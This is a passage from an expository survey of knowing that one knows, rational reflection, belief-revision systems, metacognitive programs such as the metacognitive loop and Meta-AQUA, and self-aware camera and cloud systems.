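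Greco (2014), in *Could KK Be OK?*, combines his model with contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" depends on the conversation. He argues that KK holds within each context but can fail across contexts. A person may count as knowing the time in casual talk, but asking whether they know that they know it may raise the standard, so the apparent counterexample compares knowledge by two different standards. This could explain why KK seems to fail in conversation, but the person reading the clock has the same limited eyesight when nobody is talking.

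### Learning what one knows by thinking about the world

In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow start with how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book. They recall their friends' addresses one by one and conclude that they know them all. They answer a question about their own knowledge by thinking about where their friends live. Das and Salow describe this method as the rule "If p, believe that you know that p." Anyone who applies it to something they know will reach a true conclusion.

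The conclusion must also be safe from error, and Das and Salow explain why this is a problem using the character Mr Magoo. Magoo judges the heights of trees by eye, and could easily make the same judgment about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. If a tree is 100 inches tall, he can know that it is at least 95 inches. If it is 98 inches tall, he can know only that it is at least 93, but he might still believe that he knows it is at least 95. That belief would be false, so even when the tree is 100 inches tall, his belief that he knows seems too close to error to count as knowledge.

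Das and Salow answer that a possible mistake counts against a belief only if the mistaken belief would have the same basis. For example, if you hear the doorbell and conclude that someone is at the door, you can know this even though a friend might have told you the same thing falsely on another occasion. Magoo reasons from knowledge when he looks at the 100-inch tree, but from a mere belief when he looks at the 98-inch tree. They argue that these are different bases, so his possible mistake about the shorter tree doesn't matter. They therefore reject premise 4 for knowing that one knows something. Judging that one knows a tree's height requires no margin for error beyond the one already needed to judge the height.

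Williamson replies that sharing a basis is too rigid a relation. If the reader's beliefs at positions 17 and 18 have the same basis, then by symmetry so do those at 18 and 19, and so on around the dial. A possible mistake on the far side would then count against the reader at 17. But if neighbouring beliefs never share a basis, no mistake at another position would count. He proposes instead to compare beliefs formed in similar ways, which restores the margin for error.

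Das and Salow's defence is strongest as an account of how people can come to know that they know. It is less useful for finding mistakes, because Magoo can apply the rule to a false belief as easily as to a true one, and either way he concludes that he knows. The rule also requires concepts of knowledge and self, which Das and Salow accept some knowers may lack. They restrict KK to agents who can apply the rule, so KK would not cover monkeys that monitor their memories without these concepts.

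### Things that sound wrong to say

"It's raining, but I may not know that it is" sounds odd. Das and Salow treat the oddness of similar remarks as support for KK, because if someone could know that it was raining without knowing that they knew it, they should be able to say this sincerely.

Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* argues from an even odder sentence: "If I don't know it, it's true." Kim is taking an exam and has little confidence in her answers. Suppose she knows that Padua is in Italy but doesn't know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that if KK can fail, it can fail for someone who is certain of exactly the things she is in a position to know, and he supposes Kim is such a person. She is then certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she doesn't know it.

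Dorst also assumes that certainties are stable. If you are certain that it will rain and think it might be cold, you should be certain that if it is cold, it will rain. Kim should therefore be certain that if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. By the earlier assumption, she can know this too. She could even say, "Whether or not I know it, Padua is in Italy."

Suppose someone offers Kim a bet that is off if she knows that Padua is in Italy. If she doesn't know it, she wins one cent if Padua is in Italy and loses a dollar if it isn't. Her knowledge of the conditional seems to justify taking the bet. But she can win only if she doesn't know the answer, and in that case it was irrational to risk a dollar for a cent.

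Dorst concludes that KK is true. He doesn't try to find the faulty step in the clock argument, but he must reject the principle that knowledge requires a margin for error, which premises 3 and 4 express. He points to other theories that explain why the principle seems plausible even if it is false. Opponents of KK can look for another explanation of why the sentences sound wrong, but Dorst argues that those they have offered fail.

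Ordinary speech also provides evidence against KK. In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe Doubting Dudley, who says that he knows he has hands but doesn't have 100 levels of this knowledge (knowing that he knows, knowing that he knows that he knows, and so on). He believes what he says, and he never believes anything he knows to be false, so he can't know that he has all 100 levels. But if KK is true and he knows he has hands, he must know that too. A defender of KK therefore has to conclude that Dudley doesn't know he has hands, merely because he believes he lacks some higher level of knowledge. This seems at least as hard to accept as Kim's odd sentence.

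### What to do about doubts about one's own judgment

An agent still has to decide how confident to be when it is unsure how good its judgment is. In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) considers higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one has reasoned well. In his example, a pilot flying alone calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond her original destination. She then notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgment while leaving her feeling well. Christensen argues that she should become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though the altitude gives her no direct information about it. This is true even if the altimeter is broken and her calculation was faultless, because she has no way of knowing that.

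Doubting one's confidence level doesn't always call for changing it. Ava is 70 per cent confident that the next American president will be a Democrat. She suspects that this figure isn't exactly right, but has no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so she can keep it. Brayden, a Republican, is equally confident but learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of unpleasant outcomes, so he should lower his figure.

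A natural rule for such cases is to take an average of the levels of confidence that might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be the right one. If 70 and 90 per cent are equally likely to be right, one should be 80 per cent confident. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, writes the rule as

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H)

Here P is the agent's own confidence, P′ is a set of confidences that might be ideal, and H is any statement. Under the rule, an agent that learns which confidences are ideal should adopt the ideal confidence in H.

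The clock is a counterexample. Suppose that the hand is at 17 and the reader gives 33 per cent to each of 16, 17 and 18, leaving 1 per cent for all other positions. Let H be "the hand is between 16 and 18". The reader is 99 per cent confident of H, which is ideal if the hand is at 17. If it is at 16 or 18, the ideal confidence in H is only 66 per cent, because the reader should then give 33 per cent to a position outside the range. The average is

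0.33 × 99 + 0.33 × 66 + 0.33 × 66 ≈ 76 per cent

The remaining 1 per cent hardly affects this. So a reader who follows the rule will be about 76 per cent confident of something that warrants 99 per cent confidence.

Elga's revised rule is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

The agent should now adopt the confidence that P′ would give to H after taking into account that P′ is ideal. In the clock example, if the reader learned that the confidences centred on 16 are ideal, they could infer that the hand is at 16, which would make H certain. The same is true for 17 and 18. Each 66 and 99 in the calculation becomes 100, and the average is 99 per cent, as it should be.

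Real overconfidence is still a mistake under the revised rule. Elga's character Pangloss is 99 per cent confident that peace talks will succeed, but thinks the ideal confidence is equally likely to be 99 or 66 per cent. Learning that the ideal was 66 would give him no extra information about the talks, so he should then be about 66 per cent confident. For now, he should be about 83 per cent confident, halfway between the two figures.

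The original rule fails because it does not allow uncertainty about what is rational. If H is the statement "P′ is ideal", the left side of the original formula equals 1, so P′ must be certain that it is ideal. The rule therefore requires every possible ideal agent to have perfect insight into its own rationality, much as S5 requires it for one's own knowledge.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents should make only random errors, so the clock doesn't refute the original rule. An ideal reader who knew exactly how the hand looked could perhaps work out the right confidence from its appearance. But that again assumes the reader can identify their own visual state exactly. People can't do this, so the revised rule is more useful for them.

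### Two pilots

Suppose two pilots have the same fuel, the same figures and the same altimeter reading, but only one has beliefs about the reliability of her own reasoning. The other correctly sees that altitude is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, so he stays just as confident and turns towards the distant airstrip. She lowers her confidence and lands at the nearer one. If he was short of oxygen and made a mistake, he may run out of fuel. If neither was affected, her caution means a longer journey later.

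A feeling of uncertainty like the monkeys' would not be enough to protect the pilot, because she may feel entirely confident when short of oxygen. She needs metarepresentation, in this case the belief that her own conclusion about the fuel may be unreliable. She also needs enough of a concept of self to recognize that the altimeter measures the height at which she has been breathing and thinking. Such a warning can change where she lands, although an S5 agent would gain nothing from it.

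Thinking about how well she is thinking will not always help, because lack of oxygen may impair that judgment too. A warning from the ground, or a fixed rule to choose the nearer airstrip when flying above 10,000 feet, may then be safer than more reflection.

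## Programs that track and repair their own beliefs

A program that has drawn a thousand conclusions needs some way to find the ones that lose their support when one of its starting facts turns out to be false. Similarly, a pilot who learns that her fuel calculation may be wrong has to reconsider whatever she concluded from it, such as where to land and when she will arrive. She can do this only if she remembers which conclusions depended on the calculation.

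### Storing beliefs with their reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, solves this problem by storing each belief with its justifications. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the conclusions and passes each one to the system with the reasons for it.

A justification consists of two lists of beliefs. It is valid if everything on the first list is "in", meaning the program currently accepts it, and everything on the second list is "out", meaning the program has no valid reason to accept it. A belief is in if it has at least one valid justification. A statement and its opposite are both out when the program has no valid reason to accept either, so being out is different from being false.

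The second list lets the program draw conclusions from what it does not believe, as Moore's reasoner did about whether he had a brother. Doyle called such conclusions assumptions, because the program may have to withdraw them when it learns more.

Suppose a program is helping Sam get a library book. It has six beliefs, and their labels change as it receives two pieces of news.

| Belief | Original reason | At first | Sam returns without the book | The program learns of a holiday |
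|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Today is Tuesday | Given | in | in | in |
| 2. Today is a public holiday | None | out | out | in |
| 3. The library is open | 1 is in and 2 is out | in | in | out |
| 4. Someone has borrowed the book | None | out | in | out |
| 5. The book is on the shelf | 4 is out | in | out | in |
| 6. Sam can get the book today | 3 and 5 are in | in | out | out |

When Sam returns without the book, his report contradicts belief 6. The system traces the reasons for 6 back to two assumptions, that the library is open (3) and that the book is on the shelf (5). It records that these cannot both be right and picks one to withdraw. Suppose it picks 5. It then gives belief 4 a new justification, that if the library was open and Sam still couldn't get the book, someone must have borrowed it. Because the system now believes 4, it withdraws 5, along with 6, which depends on 5.

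Many earlier programs responded to a contradiction by undoing their most recent choice, even if it was unrelated. Doyle's system considers only the assumptions behind the contradiction, but its choice among them can still be wrong. Here the program later learns that today is a public holiday, so 3 goes out. The new justification for 4 required the library to be open, so 4 goes out as well, and 5 comes back in. The program doesn't have to work out again that the book is on the shelf, because it never deleted the original justification.

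The system also rejects circular support. If two beliefs are each the only reason for the other, it accepts neither. This excludes groundless beliefs like that of the driver who trusted a bridge because he believed it was safe.

### Keeping records and knowing

Doyle first presented this method as progress towards programs that understand their own reasoning. In a later paper, Doyle preferred the name "reason maintenance" and used the word "belief" more carefully. The system uses records of inferences to update a database. Thinking of the entries as beliefs and the records as arguments is often convenient, but the method also works for other kinds of entry.

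Whether such a program knows about its knowledge or only keeps records depends on what it can do with the records. A 2004 workshop held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, concentrated on explicit self-awareness, in which a system represents knowledge about itself in a form that its general reasoning can use. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, distinguishes this from self-monitoring, in which a system checks its internal processes and intervenes in them, and from self-explanation, in which it can recount and justify its inferences.

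Doyle's system is good at explaining its beliefs. If asked why it believes that Sam can get the book, the library program can list the beliefs involved, including its assumptions. But suppose that books it assumed were on the shelf were missing in 40 of the last 100 cases. Its records might contain all the evidence for this, but the maintenance system has no procedure for counting the failures and trusting such assumptions less. A problem solver that concluded from the records that these assumptions deserve less trust would know something about its own knowledge.

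The system also cannot detect a false belief that contradicts nothing, and it doesn't check whether a justification makes sense. If the problem solver reports that the library is open because the moon is full, the system will store this reason and label the belief accordingly.

### What a rational change must satisfy

Doyle described a procedure for changing beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson instead set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, whatever the procedure. Logicians call this theory AGM, after the initials of the three surnames.

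An AGM agent's beliefs form a set K, which contains everything that follows from it. K ∗ p is the set that the agent should have after accepting new information p. The main conditions are:

- The agent believes p afterwards.
- Its new beliefs are consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- If p is compatible with K, the agent adds p and its consequences and gives up nothing.
- Logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same new beliefs.

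If p conflicts with K, the agent can make the change in two steps. It first gives up enough to stop believing ¬p, and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose the agent believes that the library is open, that the book is on the shelf, and that Sam can get the book if both are true. If it then accepts that Sam can't get the book, it must give up at least one of these three beliefs, but the conditions don't determine which. The theory assumes that the agent ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it would be to lose them, but doesn't explain where a good ranking comes from.

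The AGM agent also does not record the reasons for its beliefs. If the library program finds that it may have the wrong day and gives up "today is Tuesday", Doyle's system at once withdraws "the library is open". An AGM agent may keep that belief, because it is just another member of K. Gärdenfors defended this by arguing that people forget most of their reasons and still hold sensible beliefs, and that storing every reason takes a lot of resources. This defence is reasonable for beliefs with many sources, but weaker here, where the agent has just lost its only reason for thinking that the library is open.

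AGM agents have no beliefs about their own beliefs, and simply adding some causes trouble. Suppose an agent with negative introspection has no opinion on whether it is raining in Oslo. It therefore believes "I don't believe that it is raining in Oslo". It then learns that it is raining there. This is compatible with everything in K, since it can rain in Oslo without the agent believing it, so by the third condition the agent gives up nothing. It now believes "it is raining in Oslo and I don't believe that it is", the combination that Moore's logic ruled out. The third condition suits beliefs about an outside world that stays the same while the agent learns about it. But learning a fact changes the agent's beliefs, which can make its beliefs about them false, so an agent that keeps track of its own beliefs needs a different rule.

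### Noticing that something is wrong

Both approaches start from a sentence that conflicts with other sentences, but real failures often produce no such sentence. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot in a DARPA contest that ran into a fence it could not see. Since it had not registered an obstacle, it kept trying to move forward, and people had to shut it down before its motors burned out. The robot's beliefs were consistent with one another. If it had also expected to make progress when it drove forward, it could have noticed that it was making none.

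In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis introduced the metacognitive loop, which gives programs expectations like this one. The program first notes an anomaly, a mismatch between what it expected and what happened. It then assesses how serious the anomaly is and what could be done about it. Finally, it guides a response into place and keeps monitoring in case the response fails. Even a program that can't find the cause may benefit, because it can stop and ask for help.

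Anderson and colleagues argue that a program should mainly monitor itself, because the world is too large to model and nobody knows in advance which parts will matter. The program is small by comparison, and its designers know how to measure its performance.

Some versions of the loop deal directly with beliefs. In ordinary logic, a reasoner that accepts both a sentence and its negation can conclude anything. Active logic, which grew out of the program that solved the brother problem in real time, detects the contradiction one step after both sentences appear. The program can then stop using them until it has decided which to accept.

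Another version handles requests about trains. A user tells the program to send "the Boston train" to New York, and it sends one of several trains standing in Boston. The user says no and repeats the request. The original program would send the same train again, but the improved one treats the repetition as a sign that it chose the wrong train and picks another. If the user mentions the "Metro" and the program doesn't know the word, it asks what the word means. This comes close to knowing about one's own knowledge, because the program identifies a specific gap and acts to fill it.

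In a later, more general version, the loop is a module that engineers can attach to different host programs. Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011) explain in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* how the module links each anomaly to abstract types of failure, calculates how probable each type is, and chooses the response with the best expected result after allowing for the resources it requires.

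### A learner whose world changes

To measure what the loop adds, Anderson and colleagues gave the same task to reinforcement learners with and without it. Each learner moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After collecting a reward, it started again from a random square. It learned a value, Q, for every action in every square:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

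Here r is the reward for taking action a in square s, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action in the next square, s′. The number γ, which was 0.9, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The number α, which was 0.5, determines how far a new experience moves the old value. The learner took the action with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it made a random move to keep exploring.

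After 10,000 actions, the researchers changed the rewards and let the learner take another 10,000. They tested 22 changes and ran each one 20 times. The mildest swapped rewards of 19 and 21. The most severe swapped a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10, so the learner had to reverse its direction in every square. The researchers scored the learner on its reward per action, as a share of what an ideal policy would have earned.

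The standard learner never stops learning, so it eventually adapts to any change, but it did worse after bigger changes, with a correlation of −0.85. The simplest version of the loop compares each reward with the expected one, and after three unexpected rewards it discards everything it has learned and starts again. The other versions monitor more or respond differently.

| Learner | What it monitors | Response after three anomalies | Average score after the change |
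|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | None | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Size of rewards | Start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | Size of rewards, time between them and average reward | Start again | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | As in the sensitive loop | 80% random moves for 2,000 actions | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | As in the sensitive loop | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 actions | 0.526 |
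| Sophisticated loop | Much the same, plus how serious each anomaly is | Start again if serious, otherwise explore more | 0.567 |

The best learner scored about 7 per cent higher than the standard one, while two of the five learners that monitored themselves scored lower. Detecting a change therefore helps little without a suitable response. Starting again helped after large changes but discarded useful knowledge after small ones. Exploring reduced the learner's rewards at first but increased them later. Over the last 2,000 actions, the steady explorer scored 0.70 and the standard learner 0.60, so a longer experiment might have ranked them differently.

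The sophisticated loop did best because it matched its response to the problem. It scores each anomaly for seriousness and starts again if three anomalies total more than seven points. For example, if a valuable reward falls from 25 to 5, each anomaly scores 3 points, so three of them total 9 and the learner starts again. If the reward falls from 21 to 19, each anomaly scores 1 point, and the learner only makes more random moves for a while. Anderson and colleagues set these points by hand and tested the learner on the same 22 changes as the others, so its advantage could be smaller in a world they had not planned for.

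They also give a condition for when the loop is worth having:

D × V > F × I

D is the number of real changes the loop detects, V the average gain from responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average loss from each. If a good response gains 30 units of reward and a false alarm loses 10, the loop yields a net gain as long as it raises fewer than three false alarms for every real detection. The sensitive loop had trouble with false alarms, and in some runs it went through three or four policies although the rewards had changed only once.

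No version of the loop reliably detects an improvement in a place the learner avoids. Suppose one corner has always given 10 and the other has always taken away 10, and the bad corner now gives 50. The learner stays away from it and keeps collecting 10 from the good corner as often as before. Its expectations are all met, so it has no anomaly to note. Even when it happens to be next to the improved corner, it moves at random only 5 per cent of the time, and only one random move in four leads there, so the chance of a random move taking it there is about 1 in 80.

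Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which weakens their case for self-monitoring. They ask why a system should waste resources on changes that don't affect its performance. The improved corner is such a change, yet the learner loses 40 units a visit by missing it. They suggest making the learner visit neglected squares after an anomaly, but that would help only if something else had already gone wrong.

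It is unclear whether this learner has metacognition. Cox and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the experiment, later wrote that it was "not metacognitive in the strict sense", because the learner had no explicit store of knowledge and the loop acted on behaviour rather than beliefs. On the broader definition, it arguably counts, because the learner's expectations are a small model of how well its policy works, and discarding the policy changes what it has learned as well as its next move. But it has no information about which of its values are wrong. It resembles the rats that gave up waiting for a reward, except that the rats seemed to sense a likely mistake before the outcome, while the learner can respond only after an outcome falls short of its expectations.

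*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learner that tracks how stable its own learning is and uses this to adjust how much it learns from new experience. It can also come to rely on its learning again after a period of instability. Like the third boiling-point agent, it adjusts how much it relies on a process according to how well that process is working.

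### Explaining a failure before repairing it

Meta-AQUA, a program that Michael Cox developed in the 1990s, looks for the cause of a failure in its own reasoning. It tries to understand short stories by explaining why the characters act as they do. It examines its reasoning when a story contradicts what it expected, when it tries to form an expectation and can't, or when something happens that it had not tried to predict.

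The program keeps a trace of the reasoning that led up to the failure. It compares this trace with a library of "meta-explanations", patterns that connect a type of failure with a possible cause. The best match identifies the part of memory or reasoning that may be at fault and supplies a learning goal. A planner then chooses learning methods to achieve the goal and the order in which to apply them. If the repair works, the program won't fail in the same way on similar stories.

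Cox and colleagues illustrate the method with a person who calls a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The person had stored the name John, but under cues that didn't match the occasion. The learning goal is therefore to store the name so that similar cues will retrieve it next time. Doyle's system would only withdraw the belief "his name is Bill", because it doesn't represent how a memory search works. Meta-AQUA represents the search as well as its result, so it can repair a search that failed even though the right fact was in memory.

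Cox and Ram (1999) tested what the learning goals contribute by removing them, so that each type of failure triggered its learning methods directly. Meta-AQUA performed significantly better with the goals, because it could use them to plan its repairs so that one learning method did not undo or obstruct another. The comparison isolates the effect of the goals fairly well, because both versions had the same learning methods.

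Meta-AQUA knows more about its knowledge than the other programs do by the DARPA workshop's standard, since it reasons about its records and uses the result to decide what to learn. But it can only diagnose failures that match a pattern in its stored library of causes, and if it retrieves the wrong pattern, it may change something that was working. It also learns nothing from a wrong explanation if the rest of the story happens to fit it.

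### Using information about oneself

In *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, Cox (2005) drew a general account of self-awareness from this work. On this account, awareness in the fuller sense means understanding a situation well enough to see that it needs to change and to form a goal of changing it. A manager who says "I am aware of your problem" may lack this awareness and know only that the problem exists. Self-awareness is the same ability applied to oneself, so an agent is self-aware if it can interpret its own reasoning well enough to set itself goals for improving its knowledge.

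Cox demonstrated the first half of this account with INTRO, which combines Meta-AQUA with a planning program. INTRO's agent is in a corridor with a creature called the wumpus, which screams. Loud noises count as interesting, so INTRO looks for an explanation and finds that the wumpus screams because it is hungry. INTRO then sets a goal that nobody gave it, to remove the hunger, and the planner produces a plan to feed the wumpus.

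An unexpected scream could also mean that INTRO's knowledge of screaming is faulty, in which case it should learn instead of providing food. INTRO doesn't make this choice, because Cox programmed it to always respond by changing the world. He thinks a better system would consider how reliable its knowledge of screams is and whether any of its actions could stop them. But it would then need to judge how promising a plan was before making it. To choose well between learning and changing the world, an agent would need second-order knowledge like that of the pilot, who has to ask whether her fuel figures are wrong or her tank really is full enough.

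Cox's criterion excludes systems that only store diagnostic records, which is useful for engineers, but it seems too demanding as a general account of self-awareness. A man who knows he is bad with names and does not want to improve still knows something about himself. The criterion fits metacognitive control better than metacognitive monitoring.

It also allows an agent to be self-aware without thinking of itself as an agent. Meta-AQUA has a symbol for itself as the holder of its goals, but never uses that symbol in its reasoning. Cox found it "less than satisfactory" for a system to reason about itself without explicitly representing itself.

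Amir and colleagues describe Cassie, another program with a symbol for itself, the term "I". Cassie represents its own beliefs and can report what it has done in the right tense. They also describe KRAKEN, which collects knowledge by questioning people. The first versions had no record of why they were asking a question, so they could not choose the best way to put it or recognize that the question might annoy the user. Its developers then had KRAKEN keep a formal record of each conversation, which it could reason about. A word for itself would not have given KRAKEN the information it needed about its purposes and past questions.

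Cox and colleagues point out that neither the metacognitive loop nor Meta-AQUA has a model of what it knows, so neither can tell which tasks it is good at. The programs also have no sense of confidence while they work and can't judge whether they are getting closer to an answer. Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test before they saw it, but Meta-AQUA detects a gap in its knowledge only when it tries to use what is missing.

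## Cameras and cloud systems that choose how to monitor themselves

The learner with the metacognitive loop checked every reward against its expectations, whether or not the checks were worth the effort. On a low-power camera or a busy server, such checks take up computing time that the main task also needs. Some engineers have therefore added a component, which they call meta-self-awareness, that decides how a system should monitor itself and its surroundings. This is the highest level of self-awareness in their systems, and it is optional.

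### A component above the other levels

Lewis and colleagues describe the component in their reference architecture, a general plan that engineers can adapt to particular systems. Internal sensors measure conditions such as temperature or battery charge, and external ones, such as cameras and microphones, measure the surroundings. Awareness processes use these readings to build and update models. A separate self-expression process uses the models and the system's goals to choose actions that affect either the surroundings or the system itself, for example by slowing its processor.

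In a sensor network, one awareness process might build a map of a sensor's neighbours, another might add a history of its communication with them, and a third might track how much of the area the network covers. The meta-self-awareness process would monitor how well the algorithms behind these models work in current conditions.

Like the demand-forecasting program in the earlier example, it can then change the algorithm behind an awareness level, or switch the level off if its benefits don't justify the resources it uses. For instance, if the sensor's neighbours start moving, it might replace a slow mapping method with a faster one.

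Engineers already had designs for software that manages itself. In one widely used design, MAPE-K, the software monitors a system, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, and all four steps share a store of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues divide this knowledge into levels so that engineers can decide which kinds a system needs. They also reject the assumption that self-awareness is an extra layer added to a finished system.

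Lewis and colleagues advise engineers to include only those levels of self-awareness that bring an identified benefit, and their own main example leaves out the fifth and highest. The example is a design for cloud applications that choose among competing services whose prices and quality fluctuate. They judged it better at handling change than an older three-layer architecture, but this is not evidence that the fifth level helps, since the design didn't include it.

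Chen and colleagues do include the top level in another cloud example, a system that decides how much processing power and memory each web service should have. The system can model the services' performance with a linear model, a neural network or a regression tree, and the top level picks among them. When they scored the design options, the set of three models was no more accurate than the neural network alone (0.261 against 0.263) and had more overhead, but it scored far higher for reliability (0.7 against 0.1). Including the top level brought small gains, scoring 0.519 for accuracy and 0.541 for the quality of the system's adjustments, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It also added some overhead.

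In an experiment, the complete system did much better than one that followed simple rules. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the rules did not account for interference between services on shared machines. The complete system's lower levels can account for it, so the experiment does not show what the top level adds.

Chen and colleagues also define the ability to switch levels off, but they found no example of it being used in the research project behind their handbook. The project's top levels instead chose between methods or, in a music program, used a measure of confidence to help control the degree of stimulus awareness. Chen, Bahsoon and Yao (2020) report in *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* that engineers have since used the handbook's designs for cloud services, processors and sensor networks.

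### Cameras that auction what they track

The same project produced a network of smart cameras, which analyse their own images and report, for example, where a person is and how fast they are moving. The cameras have little computing power, so only one tracks each object at a time, and it must hand over tracking to another camera as the object moves. No central computer coordinates the cameras, and they start with no information about where the others are.

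*Learning to be Different* (2013), by Lewis, Esterle and colleagues, studies a network of cameras that hand objects over by auction. The camera tracking an object invites others to bid, and each one that can see the object bids according to how well it can track it. In simulations, closer cameras bid more. The highest bidder takes over the tracking. Each handover strengthens a link between the two cameras, and unused links fade, so a camera gradually learns which others watch neighbouring areas.

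Invitations use communication and processing resources, so each camera needs a strategy for sending them. It can hold auctions constantly, or only when an object is about to leave its view. It can invite every other camera, invite mainly those with links above a certain strength, or invite each one with a probability that depends on the strength of the link. Each schedule can be combined with each way of choosing whom to invite, which gives six strategies.

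Constantly inviting every camera gives the best tracking but requires the most invitations. The ranking of the other strategies depends on where the cameras are and how the objects move. A camera at the end of a corridor may need to invite only one neighbour, while a camera above a busy square may do better by inviting many.

In earlier work, every camera had used the same strategy throughout. Lewis and colleagues instead let each camera learn its own, with methods designed for the "multi-armed bandit" problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and can find the best one only by spending money on the others. Here, each strategy is a machine. At each time step, the camera picks a strategy and then calculates a reward:

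reward = α × tracking value − (1 − α) × invitations sent

The tracking value includes how well the camera tracked its objects and what it gained or lost by trading. The operator sets α between 0 and 1, with higher values giving more weight to good tracking and less to keeping invitations few.

Lewis and colleagues tested three learning methods. One of them, softmax, keeps the average reward x̄ of each strategy and picks strategy j with probability

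p(j) = e^(x̄ⱼ / T) / Σ e^(x̄ₖ / T)

The number T determines how strongly the camera favours strategies that have done well. With T = 0.2, it picks a strategy about 2.7 times as often as one whose average reward is 0.2 lower. With T = 0.1, the ratio is about 7.4.

Another method, UCB1, picks the strategy with the highest value of

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here n is the number of choices so far, and nⱼ is how often the camera has picked strategy j. Suppose that after 200 choices, one strategy has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and another has averaged 0.3 over 4 tries. The first scores 0.93 and the second 1.93, so the camera tries the second again. Its average is lower, but four tries are little evidence. UCB1 therefore accounts for both how good each strategy seems and how much the camera has learned about it.

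The third method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random strategy 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the one that has performed best so far. With any of these methods, a camera has to keep learning, because its best strategy may change whenever its neighbours switch strategies.

### Learning compared with random choice

Lewis and colleagues tested the network in 11 simulated settings with between 2 and 16 cameras, and on video from five real cameras following one person. Good tracking and few invitations are conflicting goals, so the researchers scored whole sets of results. If every combination of tracking quality and number of invitations is plotted as a point in a square, the score is the share of the square that at least one result in the set matches or beats on both goals.

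Adding softmax's results to those of the uniform strategies, in which all cameras do the same thing, raised this score significantly in 10 of the 12 settings. Some rise was likely anyway, because extra results can never lower the score, and the researchers tried 21 values of α for each learning method but only six uniform strategies.

Lewis, Esterle and colleagues (2015), in *Static, Dynamic and Adaptive Heterogeneity in Distributed Smart Camera Networks*, added a more informative comparison with cameras that pick a strategy at random at each step, using fixed probabilities. Like the learners, these cameras keep changing strategy, but they have no information about how well each strategy works. The table gives the scores for half of the settings.

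| Setting | Uniform strategies | With random choice added | With softmax learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cameras, 4 objects | 0.727 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| 7 cameras, 9 objects | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| 7 cameras, 9 objects, another layout | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.838 |
| 5 cameras, 3 objects | 0.852 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| 16 cameras, 5 objects | 0.687 | 0.849 | 0.823 |
| 5 real cameras, 1 person | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.931 |

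Softmax did significantly better than random choice in only three of the twelve settings and scored lower in six. Much of the apparent benefit of learning therefore comes from varying the strategy, probably because a camera that sometimes invites everyone and sometimes invites few achieves a compromise that no single strategy offers.

Learning is easier for an operator to steer than random choice. An operator who wants few invitations can set a low α, and each camera then finds suitable strategies by itself. With random choice, the operator would have to know in advance which probabilities produce the desired compromise, and these differ from one setting to another. The results of random choice also tended to cluster, while Softmax spread its results more evenly in nine of the twelve settings.

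The learners also keep trying inferior strategies to gain information, so they never achieved the extreme results that suit an operator who cares about only one goal. An engineer who could test every arrangement in advance would often do better. For the five real cameras, testing all 7,776 ways to assign the six strategies raised the score to 0.988, while the best learning method reached 0.957. But 16 cameras allow about 2.8 trillion assignments, and an engineer rarely knows beforehand how people will move.

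### A fast planner and a careful one

*Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (Ghahremani and Giese, 2021) describes HYPEZON, a program that chooses how another program should plan. Ghahremani and Giese tested it on a simulated news website. When many visitors arrive at once, the site slows down and can either add servers, which costs money, or lower the quality of its content. A single utility measure combines response time, content quality, cost and how fully the site uses its servers.

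Two planners can work out what to change. One is fast and relies on its designers' estimates of what each change will achieve. The other uses current measurements to search for the best plan, but the search can take so long that visitors have to wait.

HYPEZON chooses between its fast planner and its careful one based on the site's average response time. At first, it treats anything below 0.1 seconds as excellent and anything above 1 second as too slow. If responses are excellent, it uses the planner expected to produce the best plan and carries out that plan in full. If they are too slow, it has the fast planner deal with a single problem and then reassesses the situation. In between, it uses the best planner that can finish in time, and if neither can, it postpones some of the problems. It also takes into account the utility lost by switching, which is 2 units for a move to the fast planner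 and 200 for a move to the careful one.

One version of HYPEZON runs in every cycle of the program that manages the website, and another runs in a separate outer loop once every five cycles. Ghahremani and Giese compared both with each planner alone and with a simple switcher, which uses the fast planner when responses take more than a second and the careful one otherwise. They used traffic from three days of the 1998 football World Cup website's logs. The table gives each method's utility as a share of the best result for that day.

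| Day | Fast planner only | Careful planner only | Simple switcher | HYPEZON, every cycle | HYPEZON, every five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
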